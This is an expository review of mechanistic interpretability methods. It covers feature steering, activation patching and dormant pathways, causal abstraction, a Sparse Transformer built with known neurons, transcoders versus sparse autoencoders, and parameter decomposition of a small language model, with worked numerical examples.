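| Steered feature | AIME | GPQA |
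|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Only the last feature caused a minimal change, although the abstract describes all the changes that way. The other two cut the GPQA score by roughly half or more. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6 per cent is well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, probably because the steered model often failed to give a usable answer.

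These drops don't support the reasoning label, because steering this strongly could disrupt a model whatever the feature represents. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how much of the damage comes from size alone. The lack of improvement isn't good evidence against the label either, because a model doesn't necessarily reason better with more of a signal it already uses. Ma and colleagues treat steering performance as an unreliable guide to whether a feature encodes reasoning.

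### A task with known variables

Nobody knows what the correct features for reasoning would look like. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) chose a task for which they had a much better idea of the correct features. In this task, GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had traced this behaviour to several groups of attention heads and identified three variables that the heads use: the name to predict, the repeated name, and which of the two names comes first.

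The researchers built reference features directly from these variables. For example, the feature for "the name to predict is Mary" is a head's average activation over sentences where this is true, minus its average over all sentences. Adding the three relevant features to the overall average approximates the head's activation. The researchers then ran three tests on these reference features and on several autoencoders.

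The sufficiency test replaces the heads' activations with their reconstructions and measures how much of the model's preference for the right name survives. The necessity test removes the reconstruction and leaves only the average activation plus the reconstruction error. If the features contain everything the task needs, this should do as much damage as leaving the average alone:

necessity = 1 − |score without features − score with average only| / |normal score − score with average only|

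Suppose the model's preference is normally 3.3, falls to 0.3 when the activations are replaced with their average, and is 0.9 when the reconstruction error is added to that average. The necessity is 1 − (0.9 − 0.3)/(3.3 − 0.3) = 0.8, so the error contained some useful information.

The editing test is meant to change one variable without affecting the other two. In the main version, the researchers could change at most two features, for example by removing one and adding another. They counted how often the edited activation led the model to predict the same token as the activation from a real sentence with that change. They also measured how much of the activation each edit removed, because an autoencoder with a separate feature for every combination of names and order could otherwise pass by overwriting all three variables at once.

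Standard autoencoders trained on sentences from the task did well on sufficiency and necessity but poorly on editing. Those trained on general web text did worse on all three tests. Newer designs trained on the task, especially TopK, allowed edits about as precise as those made with the reference features. Freezing an autoencoder's directions at their random starting values made editing much less accurate, so the learned directions matter here.

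Autoencoder features can therefore give precise control over variables that a model uses. But the TopK autoencoder kept exactly three features active, matching the number of variables, and was trained only on sentences of the right kind. A researcher looking for reasoning features doesn't know how many should be active and usually has an autoencoder trained on general text. Features can also jointly preserve the information a task needs without separating it into parts that can be changed independently, as happened with the standard autoencoders.

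### When patching a part does more than patching the whole

Even a precise edit can work by switching on a dormant pathway, the problem that Makelov and colleagues described in their 2023 study. Patching from an activation a into an activation b along a direction v of length 1 gives

patched activation = b + [(a − b) · v] v

In the earlier example, a = (1, 0), b = (−1, 0) and later layers respond only to the second entry. For the diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71), the number in brackets is about 1.41, so the patch adds (1, 1) to b. The table compares this patch with three others.

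| What is patched | Result | What later layers receive |
|---|---|---|
| First entry | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second entry | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal direction | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the diagonal patch has any effect, and even patching the whole activation does nothing.

Patching a direction in a network's activations can have the same effect on the output as patching the variable the network actually uses. Makelov and colleagues describe a network that copies a number x. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second entry plus the third, so only the third entry carries the number to the output. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 3 along the direction (1, 1, 0) changes the activation from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, although the third entry is still 3.

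Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired output. On the name task, this method produced a misleading direction in one of GPT-2's MLP layers. Patching along that direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent, whereas patching the whole layer increased it by 8 per cent. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers shrank the reduction to 13.5 per cent.

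A direction trained on the residual stream, the sum passed between layers, did much better on the same checks. Patching along it reduced the preference for the correct name by 140.7 per cent, so on average the model came to favour the wrong name. Patching the whole activation reduced the preference by 123.6 per cent. Removing the part of the direction that the relevant heads cannot read still left a reduction of 127.5 per cent. The direction was also close to the one those heads respond to most.

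It is debatable whether the MLP direction is an illusion. Makelov and colleagues concede that in their small network, which path is dormant and which is real depends on the choice of axes, and that a rotation makes the diagonal direction the one that carries the signal. But in GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the activity of different components. They also consider it implausible that every MLP layer between two communicating components stores the variable, although their method could probably find a direction in each.

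Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) give a more general explanation in *Whose Effect Is It?* They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. Suppose two activations differ by (2, 2), and the output rises by 3 for each unit of the first entry and falls by 1 for each unit of the second. Patching the first entry changes the output by 6, the second by −2 and the whole activation by 4. Patching the first entry has a larger effect than patching the whole activation because the second entry offsets part of that effect, so the larger effect doesn't make the first entry a purer version of the concept.

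Distributed alignment search often trains a direction to make the new answer as probable as possible, so it tends to find parts like this. On a film-review task, a learned direction just before the output moved the model's answer three times as far as patching the whole activation did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. By their argument, some of the 140.7 per cent in GPT-2 may also come from the training method, even though that direction passed the other checks.

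### Later heads that compensate for an ablation

Ablation can also make a unit look less important than it is. In the name task, a few of GPT-2's attention heads copy the right name to the output, and backup heads can do a similar job. When researchers ablate a component, backups that normally do little may become active and restore part of the behaviour, an effect called self-repair.

Suppose the main heads contribute 2.5 to a preference of 3.3, and ablating them makes the backup heads contribute an extra 1.8. The preference then falls only to 2.6, so a researcher might conclude that the main heads contribute 0.7. Holding the backup heads at their original outputs during the ablation would lower the preference by the full 2.5.

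Both numbers are correct. The smaller one measures how much worse the model performs without the heads, and the larger one measures how much the heads contribute when the model runs normally. The larger number is the relevant one for identifying functional units, because a network can use a part even if it would work without it. A weak ablation effect is therefore poor evidence against a candidate unit unless the researcher has checked for backups.

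### Steering that spills over onto other concepts

Most steering experiments, including Wu and colleagues' insertion of a "cheese" pattern, measure only the concept they are meant to change. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured several concepts at once. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained autoencoders on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

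Judged by their activity, the features looked well separated. Most were sensitive to only one concept, though each concept was spread over many features. Mueller and colleagues then picked the feature with the largest estimated influence on each concept, set it to five times its maximum activation, and used probes on the final layer to measure the effects. They computed

selectivity = size of the effect on the intended concept / total size of the effects on unrelated concepts

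If steering moves positive sentiment by 3 and five unrelated properties by 2 each, selectivity is 3/10 = 0.3. The average was between 0.25 and 0.33 in all but one of the twelve settings, so the combined effect on other concepts was three to four times the intended effect, although the effect on each could be smaller. A few features were much more selective, scoring around 1 or higher.

The effect of steering two features at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the features act on separate subspaces, but each feature still affects several concepts. Two candidate units may therefore be separate even if neither has the single role its name implies.

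The size of the edits may explain part of the spillover. Steering a feature at five times its maximum activation pushes the network's activations to values it never produces on its own, so the result may be weak evidence about the feature's normal role. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) steered features at different strengths. At about a feature's maximum activation, the network's response to very small changes still predicted the direction of the effect for nearly all features. At five times the maximum, the prediction was off by more than half for most features.

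### How well discovery scores predict effects

Guo and colleagues mainly asked whether the scores researchers use to find features also predict the effects of intervening on those features. In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature with the highest discovery score barely changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They selected this example afterwards as an illustration, but they also prove that such scores cannot in general determine the effect of an intervention.

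If two entries of an activation are always equal and later layers use only the second, the first entry predicts the output perfectly, but editing it doesn't change the output. Cohen's d, which Ma and colleagues used to select reasoning features, is calculated from activity alone, so it can't show whether later layers use a feature.

The alternative is to use the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as each entry of the activation changes. Multiplying the gradient by a planned edit gives an estimate of the edit's effect. Across four models, this estimate predicted the direction of single-feature ablation effects in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for a linear probe. The probe scored below 50 per cent partly because it read only the last token. It therefore predicted no change for features that were active only on other tokens, and Guo and colleagues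 counted those predictions as wrong.

Features chosen by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than features chosen by correlation or by probe, so they are better candidates for changing a model's behaviour. Guo and colleagues leave open whether such a feature is the mechanism behind the behaviour. A feature could have a large effect because it disrupts many things at once.

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, used similar estimates to ask whether larger dictionaries contain more features that influence the output. They compared dictionaries of 16,384 to 1,048,576 features for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The number of features that were active at least occasionally grew by a factor of 15.6, from 15,973 to 249,566. The number with an estimated effect above a fixed threshold grew by a factor of only 4.35, from 328 to 1,427.

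Sarkar and Deka set the threshold so that 2 per cent of the 16,384 features in the smallest dictionary would pass. The starting count of 328 therefore reflects their choice of threshold and is not a finding about the network. They also found 328 in a model with over three times as many parameters, because they set its threshold in the same way. The growth to 1,427 is a real measurement, since they kept the threshold fixed for the larger dictionaries.

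The number of features with effects above a threshold can grow more slowly even if the extra features do something, because one feature can split into several weaker ones. If the threshold is 1 and a feature with an effect of 1.6 splits into two with effects of 0.8, the count falls from one to zero, although the network hasn't changed. Sarkar and Deka suspect that splitting explains why their count dipped at 65,536 features before rising again.

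The estimates also agreed poorly with actual ablations. They had a correlation of 0.36 with the effects of setting features to zero and 0.19 with the effects of setting them to their average, compared with 0.84 for exact patching. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one increased the count more than ninefold. The count therefore depends heavily on the autoencoder and does not estimate how many functional units the layer has.

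### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can also use interventions to test a proposal about a whole computation, in a framework called causal abstraction. They write down a simple algorithm, assign each of its intermediate variables to some part of the network's activity, and make matching changes to the algorithm and the network. If the network's answers change as the algorithm's do, the algorithm counts as a simplified description of the network.

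In one task with four inputs, the answer is "true" if the first pair and second pair are both equal or both unequal. One possible algorithm first computes whether the first pair is equal and stores the result as a variable. For the inputs A, A, B, C, the variable is true and the second pair is unequal, so the answer is "false". The researcher then replaces the network activity assigned to this variable with the corresponding activity from an input whose first pair is unequal. According to the algorithm, both pairs should now count as unequal, so the network should answer "true". The score is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

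The variable may be spread over many neurons, so the researcher trains a reversible mapping that converts the activation into a new list of numbers, a few of which stand for the variable. The researcher swaps those numbers, then reverses the mapping to convert the list back into an activation. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, a linear mapping, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the mapping to be linear.

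Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that almost any algorithm can match almost any network perfectly if there is no limit on the mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They assume that the set of inputs is countable (as it is for text), that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer can produce every possible output, that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and that the network solves the task. Roughly, the activation then identifies the input, so a sufficiently complex mapping can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, and then choose an activation that produces the algorithm's answer.

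Such mappings have been found in practice. For a version of the name task, Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear mappings on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task, and got 100 per cent agreement with the algorithm on test examples. One Pythia model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but a complex mapping matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training.

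Restricting the mapping to linear functions makes the test informative again. With a linear mapping, agreement rose roughly with the model's performance and was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. But this restriction assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. If a single number encodes one concept as +1 and another as −1, no rotation can separate them, and a correct algorithm might fail the test. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping should be. A practical safeguard is to train the same kind of mapping on a network with random weights and measure how much higher agreement is in the trained network.

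A linear mapping can still find a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues found a linear direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 that worked on test sentences with new names and new wording. They discovered that it relied on a dormant pathway by comparing its effect with that of patching the whole layer.

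## A language model whose units are known in advance

Makelov and colleagues could recognise a dormant pathway in GPT-2 partly because earlier research had traced how the model does the name task. Most behaviours have not been traced, so some researchers build models whose workings they partly know in advance. For autoencoders, researchers can use artificial activations with planted features, but these contain no language. *InterpBench* (2024) is a collection of 86 transformers trained to follow known circuits, but their known parts are coarse ones such as attention heads. *Pando* (2026) describes language models trained to make decisions by a known rule, so researchers know which facts in the input matter, but not which parts of the network carry them.

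In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a language model whose individual neurons are supposed to be the units it computes with, and therefore the units an extraction method should find. All three had also worked on the autoencoders with random parts.

### Eight neurons at a time

The Sparse Transformer has five layers and learned to predict the next token in short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only 8 of them can be active at any one position. For an input x, the layer computes

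MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

Multiplying V_in by x gives one number per neuron, which measures how well the input matches the neuron's key, the pattern it responds to. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopK keeps the 8 largest and sets the rest to zero. V_out contains one value vector per neuron, which is the direction the neuron adds to the output when it is active.

Suppose a smaller layer has four neurons and keeps the two largest values. If V_in · x is (3, −1, 2, 0.5), ReLU changes the −1 to 0 and TopK removes the 0.5, so the output is 3v₁ + 2v₃. A sparse autoencoder describes activations with a sum like this, but here the network computes the sum itself, so researchers can read the vectors from its weights.

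Limiting the number of active neurons makes predictions worse, but extra width can compensate. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models of different widths and sparsities. By their fitted formula, a model with 8 active neurons needs about 2.3 times as many neurons as one with 64 active to reach the same loss. All 35 models were small and trained only on children's stories, so this may not hold for larger ones.

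The neurons scored well on the usual interpretability test, in which a language model uses a description of a neuron to predict when it is active. The predictions were right 86.6 per cent of the time for 100 neurons in the Sparse Transformer, compared with 60.5 per cent for a dense model with the same loss. A dense model of the same width reached 66.7 per cent, so the improvement comes mainly from sparsity. One neuron responds to planning verbs, another to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story.

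These scores make the neurons promising candidates, but they don't show that later layers use the neurons, since features from random networks can also score well on such tests.

### Eleven neurons that predict "eat"

Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns "eat" a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and searched for a small circuit that preserves it. They used a simpler faithfulness score than Arora and colleagues, without a baseline, and added a completeness score:

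faithfulness = P(circuit alone) / P(full model)

completeness = P(model without the circuit) / P(full model)

P is the probability of the target word, and "without" means the neurons are set to zero. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name.

The circuit for "eat" has 11 neurons. Some in the first layer respond to the words "for", "something" and "to". Others in the first two layers respond to named characters and to hunger, and neurons in the last three layers promote verbs and "eat" itself. The probability of "eat" is about 0.94 with only these MLP neurons working and falls to about 0.19 without them.

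Korznikov and colleagues repeated the search on 15 more prompts. For 15 of the 16 prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reach a faithfulness of 0.95, with a median of 12. The table shows four of the circuits.

| End of the prompt | Target | Neurons | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "looking for something to" | eat | 11 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| "sitting at the dinner" | table | 19 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
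| "to find the hidden" | treasure | 12 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| "looked in the" | mirror | 3 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Three neurons are enough to predict "mirror", but they are hardly necessary, because other neurons can produce the same answer. A faithful circuit can therefore be one of several ways the model can produce a prediction.

The controls are weaker than they look. Ablating 11 random neurons left the probability of "eat" almost unchanged, but the model has 40,960 MLP neurons and at most about 400 can be active on a ten-word prompt. If the random neurons came from the whole model, most sets of 11 would contain no active neurons. Ablating 11 random active neurons would be a better comparison. In another test, setting the hunger neuron to −5 times its activation made "eat" less likely and unrelated verbs more likely. But ReLU prevents the neuron's activation from being negative, so the result is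 little evidence of its normal role.

### Sparse weights instead of sparse activity

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead limited the connections between neurons. In their sparsest models, trained to predict Python code, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. To find a circuit, they removed as many parts as they could while keeping the loss on a simple task low, fixing each removed part at its average activity. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models with similar overall loss.

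One circuit determines whether the model closes a string with a single or double quotation mark. An early MLP neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. The circuit needs only nine connections.

A circuit for closing nested lists provides stronger evidence because it led to a new prediction. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

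Weight sparsity doesn't guarantee that each neuron has a single function. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions. Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether single weights have a role that can be described. They ablated a weight, had a language model write a rule for where predictions changed, and then, in new text, restored the weight only where the rule applied. By their strictest measure, rules worked for 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, and for 9.6 per cent in another sparse model. In two dense models the figures were 1.5 and 0.4 per cent. Sparse training evidently helps, but most of the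 nonzero weights still have no short description that passes this measure.

Small circuits can also misrepresent the model they come from. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the search on a nonsense task in which the right word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Although the model doesn't do this task, the search assembled a circuit that did it with over 95 per cent accuracy, using about 30 parts compared with around 10 for choosing "he" or "she". In other circuits, some parts played different roles than in the full model. One responded to women's names in the circuit but to men's names in the full model.

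Drori also found that setting the removed parts to zero usually gives smaller circuits than setting them to their average. Korznikov and colleagues used zero, so their median of 12 neurons may be too low. Their completeness score offers some protection against finding a circuit that the model doesn't use, because removing such a circuit should do little harm. They could also check whether each neuron in the "eat" circuit is active on the same words when the rest of the model is intact.

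### Recovering the known neurons

The Sparse Transformer's main use is to test extraction methods. Korznikov and colleagues compared a sparse autoencoder with a transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate what a layer does to its input. If x is the layer's input and y its output, the two methods minimise

autoencoder loss = average of ‖y − D · TopK(E · y)‖²

transcoder loss = average of ‖y − D · TopK(E · x)‖²

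E contains the directions that features read, and D contains the directions they write. Both methods had 8,192 features with 8 active at a time, so each had exactly enough features to represent every true neuron. For each neuron's value vector, the researchers found the direction in D with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities over all neurons.

The average was 0.465 for the autoencoder and 0.709 for the transcoder. The transcoder also did better with 4 or 16 active features and with two other sparsity designs. Random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.23, so the autoencoder's score was above chance but still low. Yet its squared reconstruction error was only 0.038, on a scale where 1 means it explains nothing. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild a real layer's output well while mostly missing the vectors the layer added together.

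The transcoder's directions are also far from perfect. At the average similarity of 0.709, the closest feature accounts for only about half of a value vector's squared length. The average weights every neuron equally, including the 3.5 per cent that are almost never active, which neither method has much chance to learn.

### Why imitating the computation helps

The autoencoder can choose the wrong directions because it receives the output it has to rebuild, even though this seems to give it the easier task. Suppose a layer has two neurons and its output is (ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂)), so the true value vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). An autoencoder could use (2, −1) and (−1, 2) instead. It rebuilds (3, 0) by giving them strengths of 2 and 1, and (3, 3) by giving both a strength of 3. If two features may be active at once, these directions can rebuild every possible output.

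A transcoder can't use them in this way. When x₁ is 3 and x₂ is −3, 0 and then 3, the outputs are (3, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 3), so the strength of the feature (2, −1) would have to be 2, 2 and 3. A transcoder feature calculates its strength with one linear formula and sets negative results to zero. If that formula gives 2 at the first two inputs, it also gives 2 at the third. The true directions don't have this problem, so considering the input as well as the output rules out the incorrect dictionary.

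This advantage depends on the layer's form. In the Sparse Transformer, each neuron reads one direction, applies a threshold and writes another direction, as a transcoder feature does. Korznikov and colleagues point out that the transcoder performs best even when its number of active features differs from the layer's and it therefore can't copy the layer exactly. But its features have the same form as the neurons, which favours it in all of these comparisons.

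A transcoder trained to imitate a layer can also learn units that the layer lacks. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a layer that takes the absolute value of each input entry separately. When the training data often repeated an input whose first three entries were 1, a transcoder learned a special feature for that input, because using one feature is sparser than using three. Olah removed the special feature by also training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, a table of how much each output entry changes when each input entry changes slightly.

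Results from ordinary language models also favour transcoders. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as autoencoders. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) found that descriptions of transcoder features predicted the features' activity better than descriptions of autoencoder features did, with an accuracy of 78.7 against 70.2 per cent in one comparison on Pythia-160M. Feature absorption was about as common in transcoders as in autoencoders. Neither study could check the features against known units.

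### Compressing the layer

Korznikov and colleagues also used the model to study how polysemantic neurons arise. They trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, which has eight times as many. They measured the average activity of every dense neuron while each sparse neuron was active, and of every sparse neuron while each dense neuron was active.

About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the activity associated with a sparse neuron, and about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 per cent of each dense neuron's total. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts after "own", verbs after "they", words after "together" and expressions of time after "upon". The dense neurons' weights also resembled weighted averages of the corresponding sparse neurons' weights, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

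This shows that compressing a sparse computation into fewer neurons can produce the mixtures that superposition predicts. But the figure of 150 mostly follows from the chosen sizes, because if 8,192 neurons each use 20 of 1,024 dense ones, each dense neuron is used by an average of 160. An ordinary model also learns its task directly and may never have had a sparse version to compress.

### Whether a neuron is the right answer

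Korznikov and colleagues call the neurons an "operational ground truth" because their contributions add up exactly to each layer's output and they are easy to interpret. But later layers receive only the sum. Suppose that two neurons with value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are always active together at equal strength, and that later layers respond only to the combination, so the pair is the functional unit. A transcoder that learned a single feature for the pair, in the direction (0.71, 0.71), would have a similarity of only 0.71 to each neuron. The recovery test would lower its score for this, even though the feature matches the functional unit.

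The limit of eight active neurons makes such groupings harder to predict. It encourages the network to merge concepts such as "blue" and "square" into one neuron, as the training loss does in an autoencoder. The merged neuron is part of the Sparse Transformer's computation, whereas in an autoencoder the merging may be an artefact. Researchers could test pairs of active neurons for cohesion to find out which ones work as groups.

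Ordinary models may be organised differently, though their neurons resemble transcoder features more than researchers expected. Arora and colleagues had already found that circuits of ordinary neurons can be about as small as circuits of autoencoder features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 published transcoders and found that many features closely match a single neuron in both what they read and what they write. In late layers, these features accounted for around half or more of all feature activity.

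The matching features also recurred more reliably across random seeds. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the real layer's. The neuron-like features alone gave the same similarity, while the other features gave only about 0.05. The other features therefore capture little of how the layer responds to small changes in its input, even when they have sensible descriptions.

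These results support using neurons as a reference, but they also show that transcoders tend to copy neurons, whether or not each neuron is a functional unit. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active in one layer. Some transcoder features combined two to four neurons and responded specifically to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such combinations. If it does, a test that accepts only single neurons as correct would wrongly reject them.

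## Units sought in the weights instead of the activations

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe a network with a second network, which usually has many more units than the layer it imitates and can compute things the layer can't. Olah's transcoder, for example, learned a special feature for an input that the layer did not treat specially. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed dividing up the network's own weights instead. The weights store whatever the network learns in training, so they are a natural place to look for mechanisms. Any selection of the resulting parts is also a set of weights that the original network could run, with the same layers and nonlinear functions.

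Braun and colleagues treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and try to split it into a sum of vectors called parameter components. Suppose a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The relevant weights may belong to many neurons in several layers, but a single component can include them all. Removing that component should change the output only when the network uses the fact.

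### From whole weight vectors to rank-one pieces

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate how much each component of the weights contributes to the output on a given input. It keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the output without the others. The method recovered known mechanisms in three toy networks, including some that spanned more than one layer.

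The method was hard to use on larger networks because each component takes as much memory as the whole network, the researcher has to guess how many components an input uses, and gradients are often a poor guide to what would happen if a component were removed. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) addressed all three problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They split each weight matrix into small pieces called subcomponents, trained a function to estimate which ones matter on each input, and checked its estimates by weakening the others by random amounts. They too tested only toy networks.

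Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied the stochastic method to GPT-2 using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Suppressing one or two subcomponents in the first MLP layer made the correct sport less likely for one athlete and had little effect on the other. But two sentences produce activations in only a small part of the space. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, point out that this leaves the subcomponents unconstrained in the remaining directions, so ablating them has unpredictable effects on other text.

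In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) were the first to decompose a whole language model in this way. In addition to the random weakening used before, their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, searches for the most damaging way to weaken the subcomponents that supposedly don't matter.

### How the adversarial method works

The method writes each weight matrix W as a sum:

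W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each subcomponent UVᵀ is a rank-one matrix that measures how far the incoming activation points along one direction, V, and adds a proportional amount of another direction, U, to the output. There can be more subcomponents than the weight matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Δ is the part of the weight matrix that the subcomponents leave out, and training keeps it small.

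A separate network, trained at the same time, gives every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token position. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g)r

Here r can be any number from 0 to 1, so the subcomponent's strength lies between g and 1. It stays at full strength if g is 1 and can have any strength from nothing to full if g is 0. Training sets some values of r at random and others by searching for those that change the output most. It then adjusts the subcomponents and their importances to keep the output close to the original model's. Δ always has an importance of 0.

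The result should meet four requirements:

- **Faithfulness to the weights:** the subcomponents add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** as few of them as possible are important on any one input.
- **Faithfulness to the mechanism:** any set that contains the important ones is enough to reproduce the output.
- **Simplicity:** each one does as little as possible.

A rank-one subcomponent isn't necessarily simple. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw subcomponents that seemed to serve two unrelated computations, one when the activation pointed along V and another when it pointed the opposite way. The unity claim would be false of such a subcomponent. They therefore added a penalty that is larger for one subcomponent that is important half the time than for two that are each important a quarter of the time.

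### A matrix with two rows and two columns

Suppose a weight matrix has rows (3, 1) and (1, 1), and the two entries of the input activation stand for "blue" and "square". A blue circle gives the activation (1, 0), which the matrix maps to (3, 1). A red square gives (0, 1), which it maps to (1, 1), and a blue square gives (1, 1), which it maps to (4, 2).

One decomposition has a subcomponent A with rows (3, 0) and (1, 0), and a subcomponent B with rows (0, 1) and (0, 1). A responds to blue and writes (3, 1), while B responds to square and writes (1, 1). For a blue circle, B contributes nothing, so its strength makes no difference and only A is important.

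Splitting the matrix by rows also gives two rank-one pieces that add up to the original. C has rows (3, 1) and (0, 0), and D has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). But for a blue circle, C gives (3, 0) and D gives (0, 1), so both are important. Minimality therefore favours A and B.

### Why any combination has to work

Minimality could also reward a bad decomposition. Suppose we add a subcomponent E for blue squares, with rows (2, 2) and (1, 1). For a blue square, E gives the right output of (4, 2) by itself, so only one subcomponent seems important instead of two. Δ has to be −E to keep the total equal to the original matrix. The table shows the output for a blue square when different parts remain.

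| What remains | Output |
|---|---|
| A, B, E and Δ | (4, 2) |
| E alone | (4, 2) |
| A, B and E | (8, 4) |

E fails the third requirement because removing Δ and keeping the rest doubles the output. A researcher who only compared the full matrix with E alone would miss this and accept E. The loss of a sparse autoencoder favours merged units of this kind, and feature splitting can produce ever more of them.

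Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme version in which every training input has its own invented component that reproduces the right output. This decomposition gives the right output for every training input if a researcher always removes all the other components together, even though it is only a table of answers. Removing the others in different combinations reveals the problem, because the invented components interfere with one another.

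The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. But researchers can't test every combination, so a bad subcomponent can go undetected if neither the random choices nor the search finds a combination that exposes it.

### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

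The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The researchers decomposed the 28 million parameters outside the token embeddings. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 were used, and about 205 were important at a typical token position. The table shows the model's loss at predicting the next token. None of the decomposed versions includes Δ.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss |
|---|---|
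| Original model | 2.71 |
| All at full strength | 2.72 |
| Important ones, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 |

These differences are larger than they look, because the original model reached a loss of 2.84 after 27 per cent of its training compute and 2.94 after 12 per cent. The decomposition therefore captures the model's general behaviour but misses much of what it learned later.

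The adversarial results are worse. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in output probabilities as KL divergence, which is 0 if they don't change. It was 0.83 after a 20-step search, 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can thus change the output drastically, so the decomposition doesn't strictly meet the third requirement.

They argue that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict. With superposition, many inactive mechanisms each contribute a little interference, which normally cancels out. If 50 of them add 0.01 to some quantity and 50 subtract 0.01, the total is zero, but removing the 50 that subtract leaves 0.5. They required the search to use the same values of r across a batch of 128 passages to keep it from relying on such accidents. The 40.2 figure comes from this restricted search, so interference peculiar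 to one input can't easily explain it. They say that much better robustness is probably achievable, but they don't know how much is necessary.

### Comparison with transcoders

When each method was trained in its usual way, the decomposition damaged predictions less than transcoders did for the same number of active units. But the usual training favours the decomposition, which is trained to match the model's final output, whereas a transcoder is trained to match one layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output as well, the advantage disappeared. The best transcoders raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for the decomposition.

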